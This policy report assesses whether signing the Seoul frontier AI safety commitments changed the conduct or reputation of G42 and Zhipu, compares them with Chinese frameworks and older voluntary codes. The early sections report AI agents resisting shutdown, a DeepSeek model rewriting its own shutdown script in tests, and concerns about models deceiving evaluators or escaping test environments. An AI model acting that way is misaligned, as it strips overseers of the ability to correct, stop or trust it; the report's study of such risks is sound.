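The latest version of TC260's framework mentions the dangers of AI systems that improve themselves, deceive their evaluators or escape from a test environment, according to SecurityLab (2026), a Russian security news site. The framework sets no mandatory thresholds for the most powerful models.

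The people behind this work come mostly from the state and from research institutes. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), the acknowledgements in the 2025 version include leading laboratories, universities and companies, including Alibaba and Huawei. Neither company signed in Seoul. A new standards group on AI safety, led by the director of Shanghai AI Laboratory, first met on 31 March 2026. Its four vice-chairs come from CAICT, the national computer emergency team, a police research institute and a state body that evaluates IT security, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26* (2026). No company, including Zhipu, is represented in the group's leadership.

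Chinese officials also have their own reasons to act. Samm Sacks (2026), a China specialist at the think tank New America, argued in a Financial Times column that Chinese rules often respond to domestic incidents. She wrote that the latest TC260 framework was meant to address recent ones, including AI agents that resisted being shut down. A report linked to the internet regulator in the same month warned of attacks on power and transport networks and of a catastrophic loss of control over superintelligent AI. Sacks thought a reader could easily mistake it for an American or European document. By July 2026 the authorities had also begun building a safety benchmark for AI models, though *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* (Chen, 2026) mentions more ordinary concerns, such as data leaks and false answers.

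Binding rules seem to change behaviour faster than pledges. When Sacks visited China in the summer of 2026, many technology companies told her they were worried about complying with a new regulation on companion chatbots. Some had withdrawn their AI agents from app stores as a precaution. The Seoul commitments have not led to anything so drastic, in China or elsewhere.

The closest Chinese counterpart to what the Seoul commitments call for came from outside advisers. In July 2025 Concordia AI and the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory published a framework for other developers to adopt. It sets "yellow lines" that serve as early warnings and "red lines" that mark unacceptable risk. As a model nears a yellow line, the developer should add safeguards and oversight. Crossing a red line can lead to limits on further development or release. One red line for biology is lowering the barriers to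 acquiring and spreading harmful biological agents, and the framework names benchmarks for measuring how close a model is to crossing it. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes the laboratory's later tests of the approach on existing models.

This framework has visibly affected at least one company. DeepSeek's policy of 3 December 2026 refers to the red-line categories in the framework's second version, according to ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026). About a week earlier, Concordia AI reported that a DeepSeek model tried to rewrite its own shutdown script in 40 per cent of tests without the provider's safeguards and in 12 per cent with them. The bad publicity may have hastened the policy, but DeepSeek is very unlikely to have written twelve pages and set up an ethics committee within a week.

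DeepSeek places each new model in one of three tiers for each kind of danger the policy covers. A model in the lowest tier is weaker in that area than the best available open-weight model, and DeepSeek can release its weights under standard procedures. A model in the middle tier matches or beats the best open-weight model but falls short of the leading closed ones. DeepSeek must then compare the model with its red lines, reduce the risks, consider a phased release and get the committee's approval. A model in the top tier equals the leading closed models, and DeepSeek can release the weights only if it documents a safety margin below the red line.

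A relative scale makes some sense, because releasing a model adds little risk if attackers can already download a more dangerous one. But the lowest tier expands to cover more dangerous models whenever a rival releases something stronger, so if developers all used such a scale, they could release increasingly dangerous models without any of them facing extra checks. DeepSeek also relies on expert judgement instead of numerical limits. 刘 reported that the committee has at least seven members, drawn from DeepSeek's management and teams such as security, legal and product, and that it invites outside experts when necessary.

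No Chinese rule seems to have required this policy, and DeepSeek never signed the Seoul commitments. The advisers are the best-documented influence on the policy. Zhipu may have influenced it too, since the phased release that DeepSeek must consider resembles how Zhipu released GLM-5.3 less than four months earlier. However, there is no sign that DeepSeek had that example in mind.

### How often do Chinese developers publish safety results?

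Developers can copy promises and policies more easily than tests. SemiAnalysis, a technology research firm in California, checked 857 models that nine leading Chinese developers released between 2021 and 15 September 2026 for published safety results that it could match to a particular model. It found such results for 31 models, according to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026). Only nine models, about 1 per cent, had results available at or before launch, and SemiAnalysis found no safety disclosure for 813.

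SecurityLab reports that results for sixteen of the 31 models came after launch, often too late to inform a decision about release. The median delay was 42 days and the longest was 349. Nine models had results by launch, and the other six had no stated date. Only four of the nine sets of results available by launch described how safely the model behaved. Only three documents covered a model's ability to help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, the kind of severe risk that the Seoul commitments were about. Zhipu's GLM-5.3 came closest to having a proper assessment of these dangers.

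The count does not measure how much testing took place, because companies may test in private. DeepSeek has reportedly checked its models for self-replication and hacking skills without publishing the results. The count also gives a small variant of an old model the same weight as a new flagship. The nine developers released an average of about 95 models each, and most of those were probably never frontier models as the Seoul commitments define them. The count includes no American companies for comparison, and it starts three years before any of the nine signed the Seoul commitments.

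Even so, 31 out of 857 suggests that public testing has not become a norm in China, although many of the country's leading developers had promised greater transparency in the December 2024 commitments.

Two of the nine developers, Zhipu and MiniMax, signed the Seoul commitments. The other seven are Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent, Baidu, DeepSeek, Moonshot and StepFun. Neither press account breaks the figures down by company, so they do not show whether the signatories published more. The remark about GLM-5.3 is favourable to Zhipu, but it concerns only one model.

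Even if the breakdown put Zhipu and MiniMax ahead, that would not prove that signing made a difference, because companies choose whether to sign. A company that is already fairly open, or that wants customers abroad, is more likely both to sign an international pledge and to publish its test results. Zhipu answered the Future of Life Institute's survey when Alibaba and DeepSeek did not, which suggests it may be this kind of company.

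A better test would compare the change at Zhipu with the change at companies that never signed. To use invented numbers, if Zhipu had published results for none of its models before May 2024 and for 10 per cent of them afterwards, while the share at the other companies rose from none to 8 per cent, signing would account for about 2 of the 10 percentage points. This method assumes that Zhipu would have followed the same trend as those companies if it hadn't signed.

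The method also has a flaw as a test of whether safety practices spread. If the other companies published more because they were copying Zhipu, the gap between them would shrink, and the measured effect would be smallest when Zhipu's influence was greatest. In any case, nine results available by launch, across five years and nine companies, are too few to settle the question.

In July 2025 CAICT, a state-linked institute, released safety evaluations of fifteen models. Four were from Zhipu, a Seoul signatory, and the rest were from Alibaba (nine) and DeepSeek (two), neither of which signed. CAICT rated nine models as medium risk and two as high risk. These tests could have provided a cleaner comparison of signatories and non-signatories. But most of the published results are anonymous, according to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*, so outsiders cannot tell how Zhipu's models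 compared with the others.

### The Gulf beyond G42

G42 is the better example of a signatory changing its behaviour. It published a framework with thresholds four days before the Paris summit. G42 had other reasons to look responsible, above all its partnership with Microsoft and its need for American chips. These might have led it to publish some kind of safety policy anyway, but unlike the Seoul deadline, they do not explain why it published one with thresholds that week.

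It is harder to find anyone who followed G42. The obvious candidate is the Technology Innovation Institute, also in Abu Dhabi, but it signed the Seoul commitments on the same day as G42, so its signature was not a response to G42's. By December 2025, ten months after G42 published its framework, the institute had still not published one, although it had made the same promise. If G42's example did not lead another signatory in the same city to publish, it is unlikely to have had much influence on companies that had promised nothing.

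None of the four companies that joined the Seoul commitments in February 2025 came from the Gulf. It is unclear whether the UAE government, or any developer in Saudi Arabia or elsewhere in the region, has adopted anything comparable to G42's thresholds.

G42 could also spread its practices by contract, through the "flow-down requirements" that come with its models. A ministry or company that runs a G42 model would then follow part of G42's policy, whether or not it cares about the Seoul commitments. But G42's example of such a requirement has little to do with severe risks, and G42 has not said which customers have accepted these requirements or what happens if they break them.

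## Did signing improve the two firms' reputations?

Both firms have cited their signing of the Seoul commitments to present themselves as responsible, G42 when it announced its safety framework and Zhipu when it offered shares to investors. There is little evidence that signing changed how governments or investors treated either firm.

To show reputation laundering, a critic needs evidence that the firm used its signature (for example in press releases, investor documents or lobbying), that some audience trusted the firm more because of it, and that the firm had not earned that trust by keeping its promises.

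### Has anyone made the accusation?

Nobody appears to have published a detailed argument that G42 or Zhipu used the Seoul commitments to launder its reputation. G42's critics in Washington have mostly written about China and chips, while groups that track safety promises have focused more on the large American developers.

The closest comment on this question is a general warning from The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog non-profit that graded the sixteen original signatories nine days after the Paris summit opened. Jimmy Pham, its programme manager, said governments and civil society must make sure companies are not "profiting from the reputational benefits of safety promises" they fail to keep. The group found that ten of the sixteen had not publicly fulfilled every part of the commitment. Six got an F, and Anthropic got the highest grade, a B-.

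The Midas Project's announcement names Mistral, Meta and xAI among the companies that fell short, but does not name G42 or Zhipu. Zhipu had published no framework, so it must have been one of the ten. G42 had published its framework thirteen days before the announcement. The grades are evidence about the companies' conduct, but they do not show that signing had won any company customers, investors or official favours, which is the other half of Pham's warning.

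Signing can also damage a firm's reputation. Public lists of companies that broke a safety promise now include Zhipu, but not Alibaba or DeepSeek, because those two never signed the commitments.

### How have the firms used the signature?

When G42 announced its safety framework in February 2025, the first of four points at the top of the announcement was that it had signed the commitments in Seoul. G42 also said the framework reinforced its commitment to the Bletchley Declaration, a statement signed by governments, not companies. It described itself as a leader in AI governance and as one of the first AI firms in the Middle East with a comprehensive safety framework. It published the announcement in English, French, Spanish, German and Arabic.

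In the announcement, G42 also associated itself with respected organizations. It credited METR and SaferAI with helping to shape the framework, listed Microsoft, NVIDIA, AMD, Cerebras and Qualcomm as existing partners, and promised to work with the other signatories. Four of those five partners are chip companies, and G42 needed the US government's permission to buy the most advanced American chips. The trust of American officials therefore probably mattered most to G42, though it did not say so. G42 had just met the deadline it agreed to in Seoul, and it was reasonable for the company to publicize that.

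Zhipu's clearest use of the signature, in the prospectus for its Hong Kong share offer dated 30 December 2025, is harder to defend. Zhipu told investors that safety was its first and most important priority and that it was the only Chinese AI company to have signed the Seoul commitments alongside international peers. The second claim holds only if it refers to the original sixteen signatories of May 2024, because MiniMax and 01.AI had also signed by February 2025. Zhipu did not mention in the same passage that it had missed the deadline for publishing a safety framework. An investor could easily have concluded that Zhipu held a distinction its Chinese rivals lacked and that it had done what it promised.

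The claim was a small part of the sales pitch, however, and came in a long passage about the promise and dangers of AI. When Zhipu summarised its strengths for investors, it listed its research, range of models, academic roots, platform, open-source community and managers, but not safety. It planned to spend about 70 per cent of the money it raised on research and development, and the rest on its platform, business partnerships and general costs. Some of the research money may go to safety, but Zhipu did not set aside a share for it.

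Zhipu has also passed up obvious chances to mention the Seoul commitments. It left them out of its January 2025 statement protesting the Entity List decision, when proof of good character would have been most useful. It also didn't mention them in March 2026, when it gave shareholders a long account of its ethics reviews and AI security.

There appears to be no public record of either firm citing its signature when lobbying officials. That is weak evidence that they never did, because much lobbying happens in private.

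### Did anyone trust them more because of it?

If signing earned either firm any trust that mattered, the effect should be visible in decisions made about that firm after May 2024. The table lists the main decisions, along with two earlier events that people might otherwise attribute to the signing.

| Date | Firm | Event | After signing? | Did decision-makers cite the signature? | Other explanations |
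|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2024 | G42 | Sale of its Chinese holdings reported | No | – | American pressure over China |
| April 2024 | G42 | Microsoft announces a $1.5 billion investment | No | – | Gulf market; G42's turn away from China |
| July 2024 | G42 | House chairmen request an intelligence assessment | Yes | No | Fear that technology would reach China |
| January 2025 | Zhipu | US adds it to the Entity List | Yes | No | Alleged contribution to China's military |
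| May 2025 | G42 | US and UAE announce an AI campus in Abu Dhabi | Yes | No sign of it | Investment and diplomacy |
| November 2025 | G42 | US approves a large purchase of AI chips | Yes | No sign of it | Security conditions; investment |
| January 2026 | Zhipu | Hong Kong listing | Yes | Zhipu did, but there is no sign that investors did | Fast growth; few similar shares to buy |
| July 2026 | Zhipu | HK$31.4 billion share sale | Yes | No sign of it | Demand for Chinese AI shares |
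| July 2026 | G42 | US lifts licence requirement for AI chips | Yes | Not among the reported reasons | War with Iran; trade; investment |

#### Microsoft's investment

G42 received its most valuable Western endorsement from Microsoft on 15 April 2024, five weeks before the Seoul summit. Signing the commitments cannot have been a reason for that endorsement unless Microsoft already expected G42 to sign.

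The known terms were mainly about China. According to the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party's *Summary of Select Committee Inquiry into Microsoft/G42 Partnership* (2024), Microsoft took a stake in G42 and pledged to wind down G42's investments in China. The committee thought the deal could be very good for America, but worried that it might give Beijing a way to get American technology. In the first phase, Microsoft would restrict the transfer of sensitive technology to G42. A second phase would involve exporting such technology to the UAE, and the terms were still under negotiation in July 2024.

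Microsoft also said that a binding agreement, with assurances to both governments, would commit the partners to secure and responsible AI. G42 had therefore promised Microsoft that it would behave responsibly before it signed the Seoul commitments, and Microsoft had a stake in the company and a reason to check that it kept its promise.

G42's reputation may instead have helped it become a signatory, though this is a guess. Microsoft, which also signed the Seoul commitments, had invested in G42, and that may have made the firm look like a safer choice to the British and Korean hosts.

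G42 had sold its Chinese holdings even earlier. Export Compliance Daily reported that Mike Gallagher welcomed the sale and said there is "no such thing as a private company in China". He wanted G42 to separate from China, which a promise about AI safety would not have achieved.

#### The request for an intelligence assessment

On 11 July 2024, seven weeks after the Seoul commitments, two Republican committee chairmen wrote to Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser. They were Michael McCaul of the House Foreign Affairs Committee and John Moolenaar, Gallagher's successor at the select committee on China. They asked for the National Intelligence Council, which writes joint assessments for the American intelligence agencies, to examine G42's ties to the Chinese Communist Party and the Chinese army, and they wanted the results before G42 received any technology, services or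 research.

The House Foreign Affairs Committee's *McCaul, Moolenaar Underscore Potential Risks, Request Intelligence Briefing* (2024) includes the full letter. The chairmen described "productive conversations" with Microsoft about their concerns over China and over G42's work in digital surveillance, defence and biotechnology. They said the second phase of the partnership would need much stronger safeguards than the first. They added that the UAE's president had recently travelled to Beijing, where he reportedly discussed cooperation on AI.

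Neither chairman mentioned the Seoul commitments. This suggests that G42's signature had not become part of the debate about the company in Congress, even though it was recent and the British government had publicised it. It is unclear whether the council ever produced the assessment.

#### Chips and data centres

American policy then moved in G42's favour. During President Trump's visit to Abu Dhabi in May 2025, the US and UAE governments announced a large AI campus that G42 would build. G42 then launched Stargate UAE, a data centre project on the campus, with OpenAI, Oracle, NVIDIA, SoftBank and Cisco. In November 2025 the US Commerce Department approved selling G42 up to 35,000 of NVIDIA's most advanced chips or their equivalent, provided that G42 met security and reporting requirements.

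The biggest change came in July 2026. *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment* (Freifeld, 2026) reported that G42 and its subsidiary Core42 would no longer need licences for AI chips and servers. The Commerce Department attributed the decision to the UAE's help against Iran, including during the American and Israeli strikes that began in February 2026. It also noted that the UAE was America's largest trading partner in the Middle East and had over $1 trillion invested in the United States. The Jerusalem Post's *US rewards UAE aid in Iran war with expanded access* also describes the change as a reward for that help.

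Some critics see other motives. The same rule provided for a favourable review of chip applications involving MGX, a UAE-backed investment firm. MGX had paid for a $2 billion investment in the crypto exchange Binance with a digital currency issued by World Liberty Financial, the Trump family's crypto company. ChinaTechNews' *Trump admin export rule benefits UAE firm MGX* (2026) reports that Senator Elizabeth Warren attacked the decision and called for the commerce secretary to testify about it. None of these possible reasons for the decision, whether the war, trade or the president's family business, involves AI safety promises.

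Besides G42, Freifeld names American companies operating in the UAE that benefited from the exemption, including Amazon, xAI and Apple. Amazon and xAI signed the Seoul commitments but Apple did not, so the exemption cannot have depended on signing.

NVIDIA, OpenAI and Microsoft may have found it easier to defend working with G42 because it had made the same promises they had. None of them appears to have said so, and all had strong commercial reasons to work with a rich customer.

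#### Zhipu's share sales

Of the two firms, only Zhipu is known to have told prospective investors about its signature. Caixin's *Zhipu AI Seeks Up to $640 Million in Hong Kong IPO* (2025) reports that the offer price of HK$116.20 a share valued the company at HK$51.8 billion ($6.7 billion). Yicai Global's *Zhipu AI Soars in Hong Kong Stock Market Debut* reports that investors in Hong Kong applied for more than a thousand times the shares on offer to them, and international investors for about fifteen times. The shares rose 12 per cent on the first day of trading, 8 January 2026.

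Eleven large investors who had agreed in advance to buy shares took more than two-thirds of the offer. Such investors can usually question a company directly, and would not have needed a line in the prospectus to form a view of it. Their reasons for buying are not public, but there were obvious commercial ones. Zhipu's revenue had more than doubled every year since 2022, and it was the first company devoted to large language models to list on a stock exchange.

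Analysts' reports are a more direct guide to how investors saw Zhipu. In July 2026 the brokerage KGI (2026) compared four AI developers, all of them Seoul signatories. It described Anthropic as renowned for AI safety, among other things, and Zhipu in terms of its roots at Tsinghua University, its home-grown technology and the models it installs for governments and businesses. One broker's note is a small sample, but if signing had given Zhipu a reputation for safety among investors, it should appear in a document like this.

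Zhipu's shares then rose more than tenfold within months, Wu and Singh report in *China's Zhipu AI plans to apply for Shanghai's Sci-Tech Board listing*. In July 2026 the company sold new shares for HK$31.41 billion (about $4 billion), about seven times what it had raised in January. Baker McKenzie (2026), the law firm that advised the sale's placing agent, confirmed the July figure. The Standard's *China's Zhipu AI launches US$4 billion Hong Kong shares offering* (2026) reports that Chinese technology companies were rushing to raise money in Hong Kong at the time.

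CAISI noted in its assessment of GLM-5.2 that Zhipu was worth about $65 billion by mid-July. Over roughly the same period, the Future of Life Institute lowered Zhipu's safety grade from D to D-. Investors who were not deterred by the lower grade probably did not value the company much more highly because it had signed the Seoul commitments.

#### One signature, two outcomes

G42 and Zhipu signed the same text on the same day, but the United States has since treated them in opposite ways. G42 can buy advanced American chips without a licence. Zhipu is on the Entity List, which has limited its access to American technology and suppliers, according to eWeek.

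The firms' home governments explain Washington's different treatment of them much better than their records on the Seoul commitments do. G42 is based in the United Arab Emirates, an American ally with money to invest, while Zhipu is based in China, America's main rival. G42 met the Seoul deadline and Zhipu missed it, but the United States added Zhipu to its Entity List in January 2025, almost four weeks before the deadline, so the missed deadline cannot have been the reason.

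No evidence has surfaced that signing changed anyone's decisions about either firm. If it had, an official might have cited the signature when granting a licence, a customer might have required it in a contract, or an investor might have given it as a reason to buy. On this evidence, the signature mostly made an announcement or a prospectus look better without changing what readers did next.

The evidence is limited because people rarely give all their reasons for treating a firm well. Signing might help a firm get a friendlier meeting, a conference invitation or a more favorable newspaper article without anyone recording that the signature was a reason. Abu Dhabi's press did mention G42 alongside Google and Microsoft when it signed.

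G42 probably did gain some standing with one audience, people who work on AI safety. METR and SaferAI would have had less reason to help the company write a safety framework if it had not promised one in Seoul, and SaferAI later scored that framework well. But that standing came from publishing the framework, and only indirectly from signing the commitments.

### Had the firms earned the trust?

G42 has published a framework and a transparency report, but no external audit or test results for its thresholds. Zhipu has not published a framework, although it held back GLM-5.3's weights for safety testing.

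When G42 announced the framework, it launched the X-Risks Leaderboard, an open platform that scores AI models on risks in cybersecurity, chemistry and biology. This also counts in its favour, because it goes beyond what G42 promised in Seoul. G42 did not say in the announcement whether its own models would appear on the leaderboard, or what it would do if one scored badly.

G42 has earned some trust, but only on the subjects its framework covers. Someone who reads that it has thresholds for biological weapons, expert advisers and a governance board may conclude that it is a responsible company in general. Those measures have no bearing on whether G42 built ToTok for Emirati intelligence, or on how police forces use the products of its subsidiary Presight. If signing has made any part of G42's record look better than it should, it is probably this part, which the commitments do not cover and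 which G42 has never addressed in detail. There is no direct evidence that anyone has been misled in this way, and the House chairmen, who raised digital surveillance seven weeks after Seoul, clearly had not been.

Zhipu's problem is simpler, because it fell short on what it had promised. In Seoul, it agreed to say how dangerous a model would have to be before Zhipu held it back, and it has not done so. It has told shareholders that an ethics committee reviews its models before development, and that it forbids the use of its technology for lethal autonomous weapons or for surveillance that violates citizens' privacy. Those bans limit what customers may do rather than which models Zhipu may release.

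Its more cautious handling of GLM-5.3 came almost eight months after the prospectus, too late to justify what it had told investors.

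## What happened when other voluntary codes admitted firms with poor records?

G42 and Zhipu are only two companies, too few to show how a voluntary code affects its signatories. Some older codes have hundreds or thousands of members, and researchers have compared those members with firms that stayed out. Members of two well-known codes, the chemical industry's Responsible Care programme and the UN Global Compact, did no better than other firms on things that were expensive to change. But Global Compact members were more willing to answer their critics in public, and Responsible Care seems to have worked better once it brought in outside auditors.

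### The chemical industry's Responsible Care programme

The main American chemical trade association launched Responsible Care in October 1989, when the industry was losing the public's trust. An accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, had killed thousands of people in 1984. The share of the public with a favourable view of the industry fell from 30 per cent in 1980 to 14 per cent in 1990.

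Members set their own targets, as the Seoul signatories do. The programme listed over 100 management practices but no required results. One practice was "ongoing reduction" of waste, with no amount specified, and a company could comply by using less office paper. Members assessed their own progress each year and reported it to the association, which had never expelled a member for falling short.

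King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, tested whether membership made a difference. They studied about 1,500 American chemical firms with 3,606 facilities between 1987 and 1996. Of these firms, 130 belonged to the programme in 1990 and 160 in 1996. Larger American factories must report their releases of toxic chemicals to the government, and King and Lenox weighted each chemical by how toxic it is. They then estimated how much pollution was normal for a facility of a given size in a given branch of the industry, and scored each facility on the difference:

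relative emissions = actual emissions − emissions predicted from size and branch

A positive score means a facility is dirtier than others like it. Firms with high scores were more likely to be members, as were firms in the dirtier branches of the industry.

Members also improved no faster than non-members, and in some of the statistical models they improved more slowly. The slower pace was not statistically significant once King and Lenox controlled for lasting differences between firms, but that test relies only on the few firms that joined or left during the period. The study is therefore good evidence that the programme did not speed up its members' improvement, but weak evidence that it slowed their improvement.

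Toxic emissions across the industry fell by nearly half over the ten years. After 1990, firms outside the programme began to improve faster, while members improved at roughly the same pace as before. King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have helped by turning public attention to non-members. If so, it spread safety norms to non-members, which makes members look worse by comparison. Lenox later attributed the industry's progress more simply to public pressure and more efficient production, according to The Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002).

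The study has other limits. Members may have reported their emissions more thoroughly and so looked dirtier than they were. Nash also points out in *Industry Codes of Practice* that the study covers only toxic releases. She describes separate research on sixteen medium-sized member companies, all of which had begun to audit the safety of the carriers that moved their chemicals. Responsible Care may have changed how members treated their business partners more than how they ran their own plants.

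### Why firms with poor records join

A voluntary code can suffer from adverse selection, which means it attracts the participants its organizers least want. *The Prospects for Industry Self-Regulation of Environmental Externalities* (Lenox, 2003) explains how this can happen.

Outsiders cannot easily see how a firm behaves, so they judge it partly by what it has signed. Signing helps firms with poor records more than firms with good ones, which gain little because people already have less reason to suspect them. After an accident or in a lawsuit, a firm with a poor record can point to its membership as proof that it was not careless.

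If members had to meet a demanding standard, a firm with a poor record would have the most to fix and might well stay out. But when nobody checks and nobody risks expulsion, it can join without fixing anything. Joining then takes about the same effort for every firm, and the firms with the most to hide have the strongest reason to join. As more of them do, outsiders learn less from a firm's membership.

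An invented example shows how much less informative membership becomes when more firms with poor records join. Suppose half the firms in an industry have good records, and a share g of the good firms and a share b of the bad ones join a code. The chance that a member has a good record is then g/(g + b). A demanding code might attract 80 per cent of the good firms and 20 per cent of the bad ones, which makes the chance 80 per cent. If 80 per cent of both groups join, the chance is 50 per cent, the same as for any firm in the industry, so membership gives no information about a firm's record. If 60 per cent of the good firms and 90 per cent of the bad ones join, the chance falls to 40 per cent, and membership becomes a mild warning sign.

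Lenox distinguishes this from moral hazard, in which a firm joins in good faith but makes less effort once membership protects it. The two problems can occur together.

Responsible Care is an imperfect example of adverse selection because the association made the programme compulsory for its members, many of whom had probably joined for its lobbying rather than the label. King and Lenox also found no sign that dirty firms rushed to join after 1990 or that clean ones left in protest.

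The conditions for adverse selection were partly present in Seoul. Signing required little of companies, and the text has no procedure for expelling anyone. But with only twenty signatories and no public list of companies that declined, nobody can calculate whether firms with poor records were more likely to sign. The signatories mainly promised to publish a document by a fixed date, so anyone can see that Zhipu has not done so. Outsiders find it much harder to see whether G42 follows the framework it published, so the signatory label could mislead them more about G42's compliance.

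### Does the threat of expulsion help?

In a 2003 study, Lenox and Nash looked for adverse selection in four trade association programmes. They compared members with non-members among more than 4,000 American firms in the chemical, textile, and pulp and paper industries. By Lenox's account, firms that polluted more tended to join at least one of the programmes, while cleaner firms tended to join another. Unlike the less successful programmes, those that avoided adverse selection had a history of expelling members who did not comply.

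Lenox is right to offer expulsion only as a likely explanation, because four programmes are a very small sample and they differed in other ways, including their industries and customers.

Expulsion can also be a mild penalty. The American association of chemical distributors, which had its own code, ended three companies' memberships in 1995, according to Nash. It ended nine more after voting in 1998 to require on-site audits by an outside firm. All twelve had refused to let anyone check them, and none was expelled for polluting. The association would not name them, so their reputations suffered little.

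The distributors had a commercial reason to accept such strict rules. Chemical manufacturers already insisted on inspecting distributors, each in its own way, and one common audit was less trouble. No customer of the Seoul signatories has publicly demanded similar proof that they keep their promises.

Responsible Care later became stricter. In 2002 the industry told The Duke Chronicle that it had replaced its old codes and added a compulsory security programme with outside verification. *“Bluewashing” the Firm?* (Berliner and Prakash, 2014) dates the start of third-party monitoring to 2005 and cites later research by Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado, which found that members then began to pollute less than non-members. This before-and-after comparison within one programme is better evidence for audits than a comparison between industries, although other things may have changed in the same years.

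Outside criticism may have helped bring about the audits. In Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, King writes that a federal government report credited research by him and Lenox with a direct role in improving the programme. He has an interest in saying so, but if he is right, the groups that now grade AI companies could have a similar effect.

### The UN Global Compact

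The United Nations launched the Global Compact in July 2000 to encourage companies to respect nine principles on human rights, labour and the environment. It added a tenth, on corruption, in 2004. A company joins by sending a letter of support from its chief executive. It must then report on its progress every year, but the Compact does not verify the reports.

The Compact admits companies with poor records on purpose. Georg Kell, then its executive director, said in 2010 that it had kept its "entry barrier intentionally low" so that companies with serious problems could join, learn from others and improve. British ministers made much the same case for having China "in the room" at Seoul.

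Berliner and Prakash tested this approach on nearly 3,000 American firms from 2000 to 2010. Because firms choose whether to join, simply comparing members with non-members could mislead. The researchers therefore compared changes over time, matched members with similar non-members, and used the Compact's popularity in a firm's surroundings to help separate the effect of joining from the reasons for it. They found that members did worse than non-members on the most important and costly human rights and environmental practices, and better only on cheaper, more superficial measures.

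This resembles what critics of the Seoul commitments would fear, that a firm gains goodwill from a respected sponsor and puts its effort into appearances. But the study covers only American firms and ten very broad principles. A member can do well on one and badly on another, while a Seoul signatory either has a safety framework or does not.

*Public-Private Governance Initiatives and Corporate Responses to Stakeholder Complaints* (Thrall, 2021) found a more favourable result. It studied how the world's largest multinationals responded when a non-profit asked them to reply publicly to accusations of human rights abuses made by campaigners or unions. Global Compact members were 14.6 percentage points more likely to reply than non-members, with a margin of error from 5.2 to 24 points. The difference held when the study included only accusations that named at least four companies, so that members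 and non-members were answering the same complaint.

Thrall thinks members reply more because the UN's good name makes replying safer. A member can present the alleged abuse as a lapse by a generally responsible company. In their replies, members often mentioned their UN connection even when it was irrelevant to the accusation. This habit made companies more open, but it also let them benefit from the UN's reputation, which they may not have earned.

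The studies measured different things, so they disagree less than they seem to. The table also includes ISO 14001, an environmental management standard that requires yearly audits.

| Code | Outside audits? | What researchers measured | How members compared with non-members |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responsible Care, 1990–1996 | Not required | Toxic emissions | Improved no faster, perhaps more slowly |
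| Responsible Care, after 2005 | Yes | Pollution | Polluted less |
| ISO 14001, United States | Yes | Compliance with air pollution law | Better |
| UN Global Compact | No | Costly human rights and environmental practices | Worse |
| UN Global Compact | No | Public replies to accusations | More likely to reply |

Members of codes without audits made only fairly easy changes, such as answering a letter, while members of codes with audits also made some harder ones. Berliner and Prakash mention two exceptions to this pattern. In research on British facilities, ISO 14001 made no difference to how well they followed the rules, and members of a voluntary US Environmental Protection Agency programme cut toxic emissions more than other firms did.

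Most codes are on the weaker side of this divide. Thrall reports that only 13 per cent of initiatives involving both companies and public bodies have a way to monitor members, and 8 per cent have a way to enforce their rules. The Seoul commitments have neither. Even the Global Compact removes companies that send in no reports for two years, under rules it adopted in 2009. Zhipu signed the Seoul commitments in May 2024 and is still a signatory, although it has no framework.

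G42 fits the pattern well. It published a framework and a report, which demanded relatively little, but no external audit or test results for its thresholds. Zhipu fits poorly because it never wrote a framework, yet it held back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks, which probably demanded more. Zhipu also answered the Future of Life Institute's survey, much as Thrall would predict, though Mistral and xAI, which had also signed the commitments, did not.

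### The White House commitments

The nearest precedent within AI is a set of eight promises that companies began making to the White House in July 2023. They included red-teaming, protecting model weights and reporting what models can do. Like the Seoul commitments, they had no system for checking compliance.

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored all sixteen signatories of the White House commitments on 30 yes-or-no indicators, using only what the companies had published by the end of 2024. The average score was 53 per cent, with a range from 13 per cent for Apple to 83 per cent for OpenAI.

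The six companies in the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for developers of advanced AI, took the top six places, averaging 74 per cent compared with 41 for the other ten. Companies that signed in the first round, in July 2023, averaged 69 per cent, compared with 45 for those that signed that September. Both groups had more than fifteen months to act, so Wang and colleagues suspect that the early signatories' existing practices suited the commitments better.

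The scores are a rough guide to conduct. A company that kept a promise without publishing proof got no credit for it. Companies that make no images or sound could earn all four points for labelling AI-generated content, worth 13 percentage points, without doing anything. Some of the ten companies outside the Forum barely develop models, so promises about protecting model weights made little sense for them. Because the study includes only companies that signed, it cannot show whether signing changed anyone's behaviour.

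The Seoul signatories show the same divide. By December 2025, according to METR's list, all six Forum companies had published a safety framework, but only six of the other fourteen signatories had, including G42. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google already had something like a framework before they signed, so their frameworks are little evidence that signing had an effect. G42 had nothing comparable that outsiders knew of, so its framework is better evidence.

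## Should such firms be admitted, and on what conditions?

Zhipu had a good claim to be a Seoul signatory because it makes some of the most capable models that anyone can download. G42's claim was weaker because it has no known model of that kind, and the surveillance allegations were already public when it signed. Britain and South Korea could still defend admitting both firms, but it is harder to defend a list that doesn't show which firms have kept their commitments.

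### The case for admission

Supporters of a broad list can argue that a model capable of helping an amateur build a biological weapon is equally dangerous whatever its maker's reputation. Once the weights are public, the maker no longer decides who uses them. On this view, the hosts should choose signatories by what their models can do, regardless of reputation.

That is right about where the danger comes from, but a company's character affects how far its promise reduces the danger. Each Seoul signatory tests its own models, sets its own thresholds and judges its own safeguards, so a dishonest company could hide a bad result. American testers could check GLM-5.2 without Zhipu's help because they could download it, but outsiders could not do the same with a model that G42 ran only on a government's servers. The argument gives the hosts a reason to want both firms under some rule, but not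 to accept either firm's results without checking them.

Supporters can add that the commitments leave severe risks uncovered if capable developers do not sign them. In the UK government's press release, the Chinese researcher Yi Zeng wrote that companies and countries need to share their experience of risk assessment to avoid repeating each other's mistakes. He also wanted thresholds to be "interoperable", which they cannot be if some leading developers have none.

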